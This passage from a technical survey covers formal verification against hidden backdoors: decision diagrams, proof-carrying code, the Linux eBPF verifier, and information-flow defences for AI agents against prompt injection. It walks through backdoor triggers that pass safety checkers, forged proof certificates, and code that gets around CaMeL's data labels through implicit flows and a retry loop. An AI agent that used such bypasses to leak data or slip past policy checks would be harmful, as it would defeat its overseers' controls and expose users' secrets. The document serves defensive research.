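which needs 8 nodes if the questions run from x1 to x6. If the pairs are instead x1 with x4, x2 with x5 and x3 with x6, the same order needs 16 nodes. For n pairs the numbers are 2n + 2 and 2ⁿ⁺¹. With 32 pairs, that is 66 nodes against about 8.6 billion.

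This is because a diagram has no storage, so the node it has reached must record everything about the earlier bits that still matters. When partners are next to each other, the node must record only whether an earlier pair was both 1 and, in the middle of a pair, the value of the first bit. When all the first partners come before all the second ones, it must record the values of all the first n bits, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations, and each combination needs its own node.

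Finding the best variable order is intractable in general, but Bryant found that someone who understood the circuit could usually choose one that was good enough.

For multiplication of two n-bit numbers, every order makes the diagram for at least one output bit exponentially large. Bryant's proof uses the fact that multiplying by a power of 2 shifts the other number's bits. In any order, at least half the bits of one factor (the data bits) come in the first half, and at least half the bits of the other factor (the shift bits) come in the second half. They form at least n²/4 pairs, and each pair sends a data bit to one of fewer than 2n output positions, so some position receives at least n/8 data bits. Any of these could be the output bit, depending on the shift bits read later, so the diagram for that position needs a different node for each combination of their values, which makes at least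 2^(n/8) nodes.

At n = 64 this bound is only 256, and Bryant suspected the true size was much larger. Above 10 bits, some outputs already needed more than 100,000 nodes. *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing* (Woelfel, 2000) raised the lower bound for the middle bit of the product to 2^(n/2)/96. Woelfel later improved this to 2^(n/2)/61, or about 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers. *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) reports that this is still the best known lower bound. The best known upper bound for 64-bit numbers is around 10²⁶, so the real figure could be far higher than 70 million.

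### Compactness against answerable questions

Darwiche and Marquis compare ordered diagrams with other ways of writing Boolean functions. The table below covers part of their comparison. Each form is strictly less compact than the one above it, meaning that some functions have a reasonably small version in the upper form but not in the lower one. For the first two steps, this depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. "No" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, in which case every NP-complete problem would have a fast solution.

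| Form | Find a bad input? | Count bad inputs? | Check that two are equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of "and" and "or" gates, with negation only at the inputs | No | No | No |
| The same, if the parts joined by an "and" share no input bits | Yes | No | No |
| The same, if the alternatives joined by an "or" also never hold together | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Decision diagrams that read each bit at most once per path, in any order | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
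| Ordered decision diagrams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A list of every bad input | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two "unknown" entries are from 2002, and both forms already had fast randomised tests for equality.

If paths in a decision diagram may read the same bit repeatedly, none of the questions in the table has a fast answer unless P = NP. A path might require x5 to be 0 near the top and 1 further down, so no input could follow it, even if it led to a bad answer. Letting each path read a bit only once rules this out. The map also shows that the second form in the table is enough for someone who only wants to find bad inputs, and it can be much smaller than an ordered diagram.

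### Does compiling only move the cost?

Often it does. One example is the version of the `even` backdoor that hides K behind a one-way scrambling function. If K is its only trigger, the finished diagram still has only 66 nodes. But anyone who had the diagram could read K from it, so building it must be infeasible if the scrambling function is one-way.

In other cases the obstacle is the size of the converted formula. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can convert every formula into a reasonably small form that allows quick answers to a basic kind of query, even with unlimited time for the conversion.

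An owner can avoid the translation problem by accepting only diagrams and running them directly. The attacker then has to hand over the 66 nodes, and K with them. Restricting the model of computation has this advantage over analysing whatever arrives, but only for functions that somebody can supply as diagrams.

A circuit's design also affects how hard it is to translate into a decision diagram. *Design for Polynomial Formal Verification* (Müller, Schnieber and Drechsler, 2026) compares circuits that report, for every number i, whether at least i of their inputs are 1. With 64 inputs, building the diagrams took 1,052 seconds for a design meant to minimise delay and 0.15 seconds for one meant to be easy to check. Both designs compute the same function, so their final diagrams were the same. The difference in time came from the intermediate diagrams, which peaked at about 71 million nodes for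 the first design and under 10,000 for the second.

With 128 inputs, checking the first design timed out, while checking the second took half a second. A checker with a time limit would therefore reject the first circuit even though nothing is wrong with it. The second design also lost little efficiency. At 256 inputs it had about 6,000 gates, compared with 431,000 for the first, and its longest chain of gates was shorter, although the first design was better on both measures at 16 and 32 inputs.

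Bernasconi, Ciriani and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Verification of 2-Affine Spaces*, go further and prove in advance a limit on how much computation checking can take. They derive circuits from diagrams for functions that test whether certain bits have fixed values and whether certain pairs are equal or different. They then prove that every intermediate diagram stays small, so the total grows at most with the square of the number of inputs.

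### Useful work and current practice

Decision diagrams are too weak to hide a trigger, but they can still do some kinds of useful work. In 1986 Bryant used them to verify a 64-bit arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds, subtracts and performs logical operations. The unit had 134 input bits, and so about 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible inputs. The check took 96 minutes on a computer that ran about a million instructions a second, and the largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. Drechsler (2025) reports in *Towards LLM-based Generation of Human-Readable Proofs in Polynomial Formal Verification* that verifying fast adders with more than a thousand bits takes a few seconds.

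Modern software can also handle much larger diagrams. *Efficient Binary Decision Diagram Manipulation in External Memory* (2021) describes a package that keeps diagrams on disk. The package compared two versions of a memory controller whose diagrams had about 27 billion nodes each. *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (Sølvsten and van de Pol, 2025) extends the package to systems that change state over time, where a diagram can represent the set of states a system might reach. But even when a small diagram describes each step of such a system, deciding whether a long series of steps can reach a bad state is intractable in general.

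However, diagrams are no longer the leading method for comparing ordinary circuits. Thornton writes that satisfiability sweeping and computer algebra have settled that problem in practice. Sweeping runs two circuits on sample inputs to find internal points that seem to behave alike, then uses a solver to prove that they match and merges them (*ReVEAL*, 2025). The samples only suggest which points to check, so missing a rare trigger can't make the method wrongly conclude that the circuits are equal. Sweeping works best when the circuits have many matching parts. In tests on encryption circuits, *FORWORD* (2025) merged about half the nodes, after which proving equality was trivial.

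Multiplier circuits can now be verified too. Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) certified 192 of them, with 64-bit operands, in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*. Their method turns each gate into an equation, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, and proves from these equations that the output equals the product of the inputs. A SAT solver handles the parts where the algebraic expressions would grow too large.

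Earlier tools produced certificates for the algebra and for the solver's work, but nothing tied either certificate to the circuit file, so a translation error could have led to a valid proof about a different circuit. To prevent this, Kaufmann and Saccomani combined both certificates into one theorem about the file itself. The proof checker Lean verifies this theorem in under seven minutes per circuit.

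## Programs that carry their own proofs

Ordinary machine code can also carry a proof of safety. In proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee tried out in 1996, the supplier of a program attaches the proof and the host computer checks it. The supplier has to find the proof, but doesn't need a total language or a small decision diagram. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, now uses a related method in which the kernel constructs the argument itself and the supplier attaches nothing.

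Both methods cover every input, including triggers that no test would find. But they mainly prove that a program stays within its permitted memory and stops in time. The backdoored `even` does both, so such proofs would not reveal its backdoor.

### How the host checks a proof

The host first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts. A precondition lists the facts that the host guarantees whenever it calls a program. A set of rules defines what counts as a valid proof. A procedure turns the code of any program into a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program never breaks the policy. The supplier has to prove that statement. The host generates the statement again from the code it receives, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one.

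The policy for Necula and Lee's packet filters, which accept or reject incoming packets, guarantees that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. A filter reads memory in words of 8 bytes, and it may read the word at a given position in the packet only if the position is a multiple of 8, is not negative and is less than the packet's length. Here is a small filter for that policy:

```
1:  a = the word at position 0
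2:  i = a AND 120
3:  if i >= length:  answer "reject"
4:  b = the word at position i
5:  if b = 7:  answer "accept";  otherwise answer "reject"
```

Line 2 keeps four bits of a and sets the others to 0. Those four bits are worth 8, 16, 32 and 64, so i is a multiple of 8 between 0 and 120.

The host works backwards from the end. Line 5 reads no memory, so it requires nothing. Line 4 requires position i to be readable. The program gets past line 3 only if i is less than the length, which weakens the requirement to "if i < length, then position i is readable". At line 2 the host replaces i with a AND 120, and line 1 adds a requirement of its own. The statement to prove, for every packet that the precondition allows, is therefore:

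position 0 is readable, and if (a AND 120) < length, then position (a AND 120) is readable.

The proof is short. Position 0 is readable because the length is at least 64. a AND 120 is a nonnegative multiple of 8, and the "if" ensures that it is less than the length.

If the supplier deletes line 3, the statement loses its "if" and becomes false, because i could be 120 in a packet of 64 bytes, so no valid proof exists for that version. But if the supplier also changes 120 to 56, i can never exceed 56, and the filter is safe without a length check. Proof-carrying code makes programs faster by letting suppliers remove checks that the proof shows to be unnecessary.

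### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code and produced a proof for each.

| Packets that the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
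| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. The theorem prover, which its makers called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find one and sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. The proof checker was only about five pages of C.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The usual method at the time, an interpreter that checked every memory access while the filter ran, was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than filters with checks inserted into their machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. At the network's rate of about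 1,000 packets a second, that took about 1.2 seconds and 28 seconds.

These filters were easy cases because the policy allowed only forward jumps, which rules out loops and ensures that every filter stops. Necula and Lee also tried a checksum routine with a loop. For its proof, they had to write a loop invariant by hand, which is a statement that is true on every pass through the loop. They considered the need for such invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

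### The Linux kernel's verifier

eBPF is a system that lets users load small programs into a running Linux kernel, for example to filter traffic or to monitor performance. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier has to accept it.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier starts at the first instruction and follows the possible paths through the program, recording what each register (a storage slot in the processor) might contain. For ordinary numbers, the record consists of four ranges and a list of the bits whose values are known (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026, *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*). Each range treats the register as a 64-bit or 32-bit number, with or without a sign.

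Suppose a program loads one byte from a packet. The verifier records that the value is between 0 and 255 and that the top 56 bits are 0. If the program multiplies it by 14, the verifier records a maximum of 3,570 and a last bit of 0, since any multiple of 14 is even. If the program instead tests whether the byte is greater than 8, the verifier follows both outcomes, recording a minimum of 9 on one path and a maximum of 8 on the other.

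Packet access is checked in much the same way. Before reading the first 14 bytes, a program must compare the position 14 bytes from the packet's start with the packet's end. On the path where the packet is long enough, the verifier marks those bytes as readable. The programmer still has to write the check, like line 3 of the small filter, but doesn't have to prove that it is sufficient.

Each branch can double the number of paths, so the verifier abandons a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier also explores at most one million instructions during the analysis, and programs from users without special privileges can contain at most 4,096 instructions.

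*Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) notes that Linux has allowed bounded loops since version 5.3. If the verifier has to follow a ten-instruction loop round by round, though, it uses up its instruction budget after 100,000 rounds, even if the loop plainly ends. Accepted programs therefore always halt, as in a total language, but the kernel gets that guarantee by rejecting any program it can't finish analysing.

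*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) lists the other properties the verifier tries to enforce. A program must release any memory and locks it takes, may hold only one lock at a time, and may not pass kernel addresses to users. These properties all concern how the program interacts with the kernel, and none requires the program to do its intended job.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

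A verifier like this one has to be sound but doesn't have to be complete. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026) sets the same standard for a similar tool.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives a good example of what gets lost. A program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and may take up the remaining 800 − u bytes. It can never run past the end, because u + (800 − u) = 800.

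The verifier rejects this program. It records that the starting position and the permitted length are each between 0 and 800, but not that the two are connected. By its calculation, the second record might end at byte 1,600.

Programmers have to rewrite such programs until the verifier accepts them, often by trial and error. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed a kernel change that brings back proof-carrying code only for these cases. When the verifier cannot show that an access is safe, it writes a formula stating that the program takes this path and the access goes out of bounds. A solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that the formula can never be true, and the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

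This method let the kernel load 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The only new code the kernel has to trust is the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines, rather than the solver, which has more than 500,000.

### Errors in checkers

Cai and colleagues found 13 errors in those 5,000 lines when they tried to prove the checker correct. For some proof steps, the checker accepted the supplier's stated conclusion without checking it. Another rule was correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-size numbers that computers use, where a product can overflow. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 comes out as −128. One false step is enough to prove anything, and Cai and colleagues built forged certificates that the checker accepted for any program.

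*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) points to bugs in the Linux verifier itself that could let malicious programs through. Some of these bugs became published security vulnerabilities.

A checker with such an error in effect has its own trigger, which is a program. As with the backdoored `even`, the trigger's rarity hardly matters if an attacker knows it.

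One remedy is to make the checker very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes one small enough for people to examine in machine language, and lists the checker and the specification of safety as the two things the user still has to trust. It cites a finding that the first web browsers to run Java programs averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines.

Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, with machine-checked proofs that it accepts a certificate only if the failure formula can never be true, that it handles memory correctly, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. On 1,588 files of real eBPF programs, it reached the same verdicts as the old checker, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362. It also rejected the forged certificates and ran 1.3 times as fast. Users still have to trust the C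 compiler, a description of how the kernel behaves, and the part of the verifier that writes the failure formula. If that part writes the wrong formula, Keel can accept a valid proof that doesn't show the program is safe.

A long-running bug in the Linux verifier shows why the exact scope of such proofs matters. The tool Agni has proved that the verifier tracks arithmetic and branches soundly in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. This means that the verifier's record for a register includes every value the register can hold at run time. The proof doesn't restrict what the verifier records on paths that no run can take.

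Vishwanathan and colleagues describe what happened on those paths. Suppose the known bits show that a register holds exactly 15, but its recorded range is still 0 to 15. The program tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, treated success as possible, and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining this with the known bits then gave a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. No number fits that range, so the path is impossible and the verifier should have dropped it. Instead, it reset the range to "any value" and continued along the path, sometimes rejecting the program because of what it found there.

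This problem let nothing dangerous through, and the soundness theorem remained true. But problems of this kind lasted for more than three years. In one reported case, the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, which cut off connections for an entire cluster of computers. Vishwanathan and colleagues' fix detects impossible records immediately but reduces performance by an average of 1.48%.

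### A trigger that passes every check

Now add a backdoor to the small filter, between lines 4 and 5:

```
if b = K:  answer "accept"
```

K is a 64-bit number that only the attacker knows. The new line compares K with b, a number that the program has already read, so it needs no permission to read anything else. Working backwards, the host gets a condition of the form "if b = K, nothing is required, and otherwise nothing is required". This condition simplifies away, so the old proof works with hardly a change. Necula and Lee's policy places no condition on the filter's answer, so the backdoored filter is safe as the policy defines safety.

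The same trick works with eBPF. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* gives the example of a program that drops all incoming UDP packets. An attacker could add an exception for packets that contain K. If the program checks the packet's length before looking for K, every read stays in bounds and the program stops after a few more instructions, so the exception gives the verifier no reason to reject the program.

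The verifier follows both outcomes of the comparison with K, and the host's condition covers both, so the check includes the trigger, which a test would miss. If the backdoor wrote to forbidden memory when b = K, the verifier would reject the program, and no valid proof could exist. Nobody would have to find K. Even if the program hid K behind a one-way scrambling function, the checker could examine what happens after a match without knowing which input produces one.

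These methods exclude one class of backdoors, those that harm the host by breaking the policy. This is an advantage over testing, especially for a kernel, where a single bad write can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The methods can't exclude or flag a backdoor whose harm lies in a permitted action, such as accepting the wrong packet, because the checker treats a legitimate comparison and a malicious one the same way.

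Permitted actions can do a lot of damage. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, in *KRAKENGUARD*, warn that a process with permission to load eBPF programs can use them to trace sensitive activity or disrupt the system, despite the verifier. (Languages that control where information may flow deal with part of this problem.)

### Who pays for the proof

Proof-carrying code leaves most of the work to the supplier. The host checked each of the 1996 filters in milliseconds, while the supplier needed seconds of computing and occasional human effort. With the Linux verifier, the host has to construct every safety argument within its resource limits, and programmers have extra work when the verifier rejects a safe program.

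In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes moving more of the work back to the supplier. The certificate would include the loop invariants. The kernel would check that each invariant holds when the loop begins, that one round preserves it, and that it justifies every memory access, without following the loop round by round. An early prototype does this for some eBPF programs.

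Proving deeper properties takes the supplier much more work. Keel replaces a checker of about 5,000 lines. The proof that its C code matches its specification has 52,398 lines, and the proof of its limits on time and memory has another 12,863. Until recently, the amount of work involved was the best argument against asking for proofs at all.

AI models now do much of this work. Cai and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop Keel's proofs in Lean and to help write the checker. The researchers didn't have to trust the models' reasoning, because Lean checks every proof. A model can fail to produce a proof, or produce a needlessly long one, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless Lean itself has an error. The work suits AI models well because people can rely on a proof without knowing why it is right or who wrote it.

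*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often language models could write programs with machine-checked proofs. The results depend heavily on the programming language. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust programs) use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, while a Lean proof usually must spell out more of them.

| Language | Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
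| Dafny | Restore missing proof hints (782 tasks, DafnyBench) | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Dafny | Write program and proof (157 tasks, Verina) | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Verus | Write program and proof (Verina tasks) | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Lean | Write program and proof (4,006 tasks, FVAPPS) | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The Verina rows use the same problems, so the gap between 76.4% and 30.7% comes from the language and its tools, or from how much the models were trained on them. The Lean row uses different tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

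Scores on the first task have risen quickly, from a best of about 68% in the original DafnyBench study to about 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes the rise to better models, since the tasks stayed the same. All the figures in the table are from September 2025, which is a long time ago for AI models. Keel is more recent, and its proofs are far longer than a typical benchmark answer, but experts directed the models.

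### Cheaper proofs and better specifications

In the DafnyBench tasks, the model must keep to the specification it is given. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that the benchmark doesn't fully test whether models can repair a faulty specification. A high score therefore shows that proofs have become easy to produce, but it is little evidence that the theorems are worth proving.

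A weak specification can make a proof almost useless. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A model that fails to prove the full version might prove the weak one instead, and Lean would accept that proof too.

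The backdoored packet filters have the same problem. Proof-carrying code lets the host require a postcondition, a statement that must be true when the program finishes. For the program that drops UDP packets, the host could add one sentence to the policy requiring the answer "drop" for every UDP packet and "pass" for every other packet. The backdoored version would then have no valid proof, because it passes a UDP packet containing K. The version without the backdoor would still be easy to prove.

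That sentence was possible only because the filter's job is so simple. If the job is to drop packets that "belong to an attack", nobody can write the exact condition. Letting the supplier write the specification doesn't solve this, because a dishonest supplier can list K as an exception, and the proof will then be valid. The host would have to read the specification and ask why the exception is there. This is easier than reading the code if the specification is much shorter, but many programs' specifications aren't.

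Even memory safety is hard to specify. Fink calls the shared safety policy a central design problem for proof-carrying eBPF. The policy has to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and it has to be updated as the kernel changes. AI models could help draft the policy, but Lean can't check that it includes everything the kernel's owners care about.

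When people can state exactly what they want, proofs that take less work to produce make hidden errors easier to find. Cai and colleagues chose the theorems for Keel themselves and left much of the proving to the models. One theorem was that every rewriting rule holds for fixed-size numbers. They discovered the faulty multiplication rule when its proof failed.

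## Languages that limit what a program can do or reveal

The backdoored packet filter passed every memory check because it did harm through an action it was allowed to take. Some languages leave a hidden process like this in place but take away its means of doing harm, by stopping the program from revealing private data or from using files and network connections it wasn't given. These languages turn Lampson's confinement into language rules, so a checker can often establish it before the program runs, without anyone having to find or understand the hidden process. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied these languages to AI agents. The languages worked well against attacks, but the agents sometimes completed much less useful work.

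### Keeping secrets out of public outputs

A program satisfies noninterference if its public outputs do not change when its secret inputs change. If P(p, s) stands for the public output on public input p and secret input s, the requirement is

P(p, s) = P(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

Tomé Cortiñas (2022), in *Foundations of Information-Flow Control and Effects*, notes that the exact meaning depends on what an attacker can observe, which might include whether the program stops or when each output appears. The definition compares two runs, so watching a single run can't reveal a violation.

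Pérez-Acle showed that no procedure can confirm confidentiality for every program, so these languages use stricter rules that are easy to check. The programmer labels each variable public or secret. An expression counts as secret if it reads any secret variable. The checker also tracks a "context", which starts public and becomes secret inside any branch whose condition is secret.

```
assignment:   x := e
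    allowed if x is secret,
    or if e and the context are both public

branching:    if e:  A   otherwise:  B
    if e is secret, check A and B in a secret context
    if e is public, check A and B in the current context
```

With more than two levels, the assignment rule becomes level(e) ⊔ context ⊑ level(x). Here ⊑ means "may flow to", and ⊔ gives the least restrictive level that both its arguments may flow to.

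Take a program that works out a customer's tax and then bills for the service. The income is secret, and the bill is public because the program's owner reads it. Lampson listed the bill as one way for such a service to leak data, and this line does it:

```
bill := 100 + (last digit of income)
```

The expression reads a secret variable and the line assigns the result to a public one, so the checker rejects it. This is an explicit leak, because the program copies secret data directly. An implicit leak is less obvious:

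```
bill := 100
if income > 50000:  bill := 101
```

Both assignments copy constants, which are public. But the condition reads the income, so the checker examines `bill := 101` in a secret context and rejects it. Without the branching rule, the owner could learn from the bill whether the customer earns more than 50,000.

Changing 101 to 100 makes the bill 100 whatever the income is. The program then satisfies noninterference, but the checker still rejects it. Tomé Cortiñas notes that such mechanisms are sound but not complete.

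The rules cover triggers too. Suppose the program leaks only when a public request number equals the attacker's K:

```
if request = K:  bill := income
```

The condition is public, but the assignment inside the branch copies a secret into the bill, so the checker rejects the program without anyone having to find K. However, the checker accepts the backdoored `even`. If its input is public, the program contains no secrets. If its input is secret, its answer is secret too, and the rules don't require it to be correct.

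### Code that can use only what it has been handed

In most languages, any piece of code can open a file by giving its name. In an object-capability language, code needs a capability, which is a value such as an open file or a network connection that lets the code that holds it perform certain actions. Code can't forge capabilities and can only use those that other code has passed to it, so a reviewer can tell whether a function can use the network by checking whether it has received a network capability.

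Choudhury and Krishnaswami (2019), in *Recovering Purity with Comonads and Capabilities*, built a type system on this idea and proved that it works as intended. One of their examples is a function that takes a list of output channels and a piece of text. Its type guarantees that it holds no channels of its own, so it can print to the screen only if the caller passes it the screen. A reader who sees the function called with an empty list knows, without reading its code, that it can't print anything.

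The same reasoning applies to code that hasn't been written yet. *LACUNA* (2026) treats an agent's work as filling gaps in a program. If a capability is not available at a gap, no code that fills the gap can use it.

A single carelessly written library function can break these guarantees. If the standard library lets any program print to the screen, a program without a screen capability can still print. Choudhury and Krishnaswami write that the developers of Joe-E, a capability-safe version of Java, had to put massive effort into rewriting Java's standard library. Choudhury and Krishnaswami's own system lets programmers start with every library function marked as unsafe and approve functions one at a time.

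### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

An AI agent is a model that can call tools, for example to read email or send money. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The hidden process arrives with the data, so inspecting the agent's software beforehand won't find it.

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposed that agents should "generate, verify, then execute". For example, a model asked to summarise the user's email first writes a plan that lists each tool call and where its result goes. A checker compares the plan with a policy, such as a rule that the contents of fetched mail must never reach the body of a message to an outside address. The plan runs only if it passes. An instruction injected in an email can't add a step, because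 the model writes the plan before the email is fetched. If a misleading tool description leads the model to include a forbidden step, the checker detects it in the plan.

The policy can still be incomplete. Meijer gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The model may plan to delete every text file because that plan is shorter, and the two files would be gone afterwards. The checker rejects the plan only if the specification also requires all other files to remain.

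AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) works out a later version of the proposal in Lean. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. The rules for proving "no deletion" cover only finishing and reading, so a plan that contains a deletion has no proof. The steps after a read can depend on the file's contents, so the proof has to cover all possible contents, including text an attacker has planted.

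The proof doesn't cover whether the agent reads the right files or keeps them confidential. It also assumes that the component carrying out the plan follows it correctly, because a faulty one could delete a file while reporting that it had read it. In another talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) suggests using automatic solvers to check plans against a company's business rules, so that developers wouldn't have to trust the model. In 2025 Meijer acknowledged that nobody had formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's usefulness.

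### CaMeL and two ways around it

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, as described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), also separates planning from reading, but it checks the flow of data while the plan runs. A privileged model writes the plan as code and never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the code, labels each value by its source, and checks the labels before sensitive tool calls.

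Garby and colleagues found that code could get around these labels. The trick goes back to the 1970s and looks roughly like this:

```
rich := true
tmp := true
if balance > threshold:  tmp := false
if tmp:  rich := false
if rich:  email the attacker
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then skips its assignment, so `rich` remains true and keeps its public label. The program sends the email because `rich` is true and labeled public. If the balance is lower, `tmp` remains true, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

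The typing rules for assignment and branching prevent this because they apply to both branches, whichever one runs. The third line forces `tmp` to be secret, and the fourth then forces `rich` to be secret, so the program would send the email from a secret context.

The other leak is outside the labelled code. When CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt, an ordinary Python loop tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one bit, and an attacker who can use the loop repeatedly can extract the whole secret.

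Garby and colleagues designed a language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. They proved in Lean that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, including programs that run code generated by a model. The theorem accounts for the model's randomness but doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program stops. If a plan doesn't use the language's explicit exceptions, even a fully compromised model can't violate the policy. Users still have to label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

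### What the restrictions cost

AgentDojo is a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with prompt injections. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They also report results for TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system, TACIT, in which the agent acts by writing code in Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities each function holds. The agent receives secret files in a wrapper and can process their contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. For example, it can use a function that counts the words in a secret file, and the result comes back in another wrapper, but a function that sends the text over the network doesn't compile.

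| System and tasks | Solved without the restriction | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| TypeGuard, Slack messages | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| TACIT, airline customer service, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| TACIT, retail customer service, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT, software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

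Policy checks stop CaMeL from completing almost half the banking tasks it could otherwise solve. The estimates are rough because there are only 16 different tasks, but TypeGuard lost a similar share. TACIT lost almost none, though its three rows mostly measure how well a model can write typed code instead of calling tools in the usual way. They are much weaker evidence of how many tasks become impossible when information can't flow freely.

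In the runs that finished, CaMeL blocked all 588 attacks with its checks on, and only 5 of 622 succeeded with them off. Against these fixed attacks, the checks seem to add little protection for the number of tasks lost. Separating the two models already stops most of the attacks, because in about two thirds of the pairs the attack needs a step that would never appear in a plan written beforehand. A determined attacker would adapt, however, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

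Many of the lost tasks require an agent to act on data it has no reason to trust. For example, a user might ask it to pay a bill using details from a file, but the payment tool accepts only trusted data. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can "endorse" such data by declaring in the plan that a particular value may reach a sensitive tool. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori solved 36 of 48 tasks with endorsement and 30 without.

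Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsement prevents this attack, but it also stops the agent from making the payment when the file is genuine.

TACIT's security tests checked the agent's output for secrets in 131 trials per model, 120 with injections and 11 in which the user's own request was malicious. Neither of the two models leaked a secret with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Compiler enforcement removed this difference between the models, which is an advantage over relying on a model's training.

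Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on four of AgentDojo's task collections, and it blocked every injection except one. According to Garby and colleagues, the benchmark counted that injection as successful because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

### Information that has to get out

A strict ban on leaks would make many ordinary programs impossible. A login page that displays "wrong password" reveals something about the password, so it violates noninterference. Languages therefore allow declassification, which deliberately makes some secret information public. Someone must decide what information to release, and a hidden process can misuse any exception that is too broad.

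Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, concluded that noninterference was too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid an agent to call any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something secret. Their system FIDES, developed at Microsoft, guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from sending secret data directly. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. In the tax example, a property of this kind would rule out the bill that contains a digit of the income, but not the bill that changes with a condition.

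FIDES also limits how much information an exception can carry. The planning model can leave an email in a variable and ask an isolated model a yes-or-no question about it. The answer carries at most one bit, so a policy that forbids free text may allow it. A single bit is hard to turn into an injected instruction, but single bits can accumulate, as CaMeL's retry loop shows. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under enforced policies.

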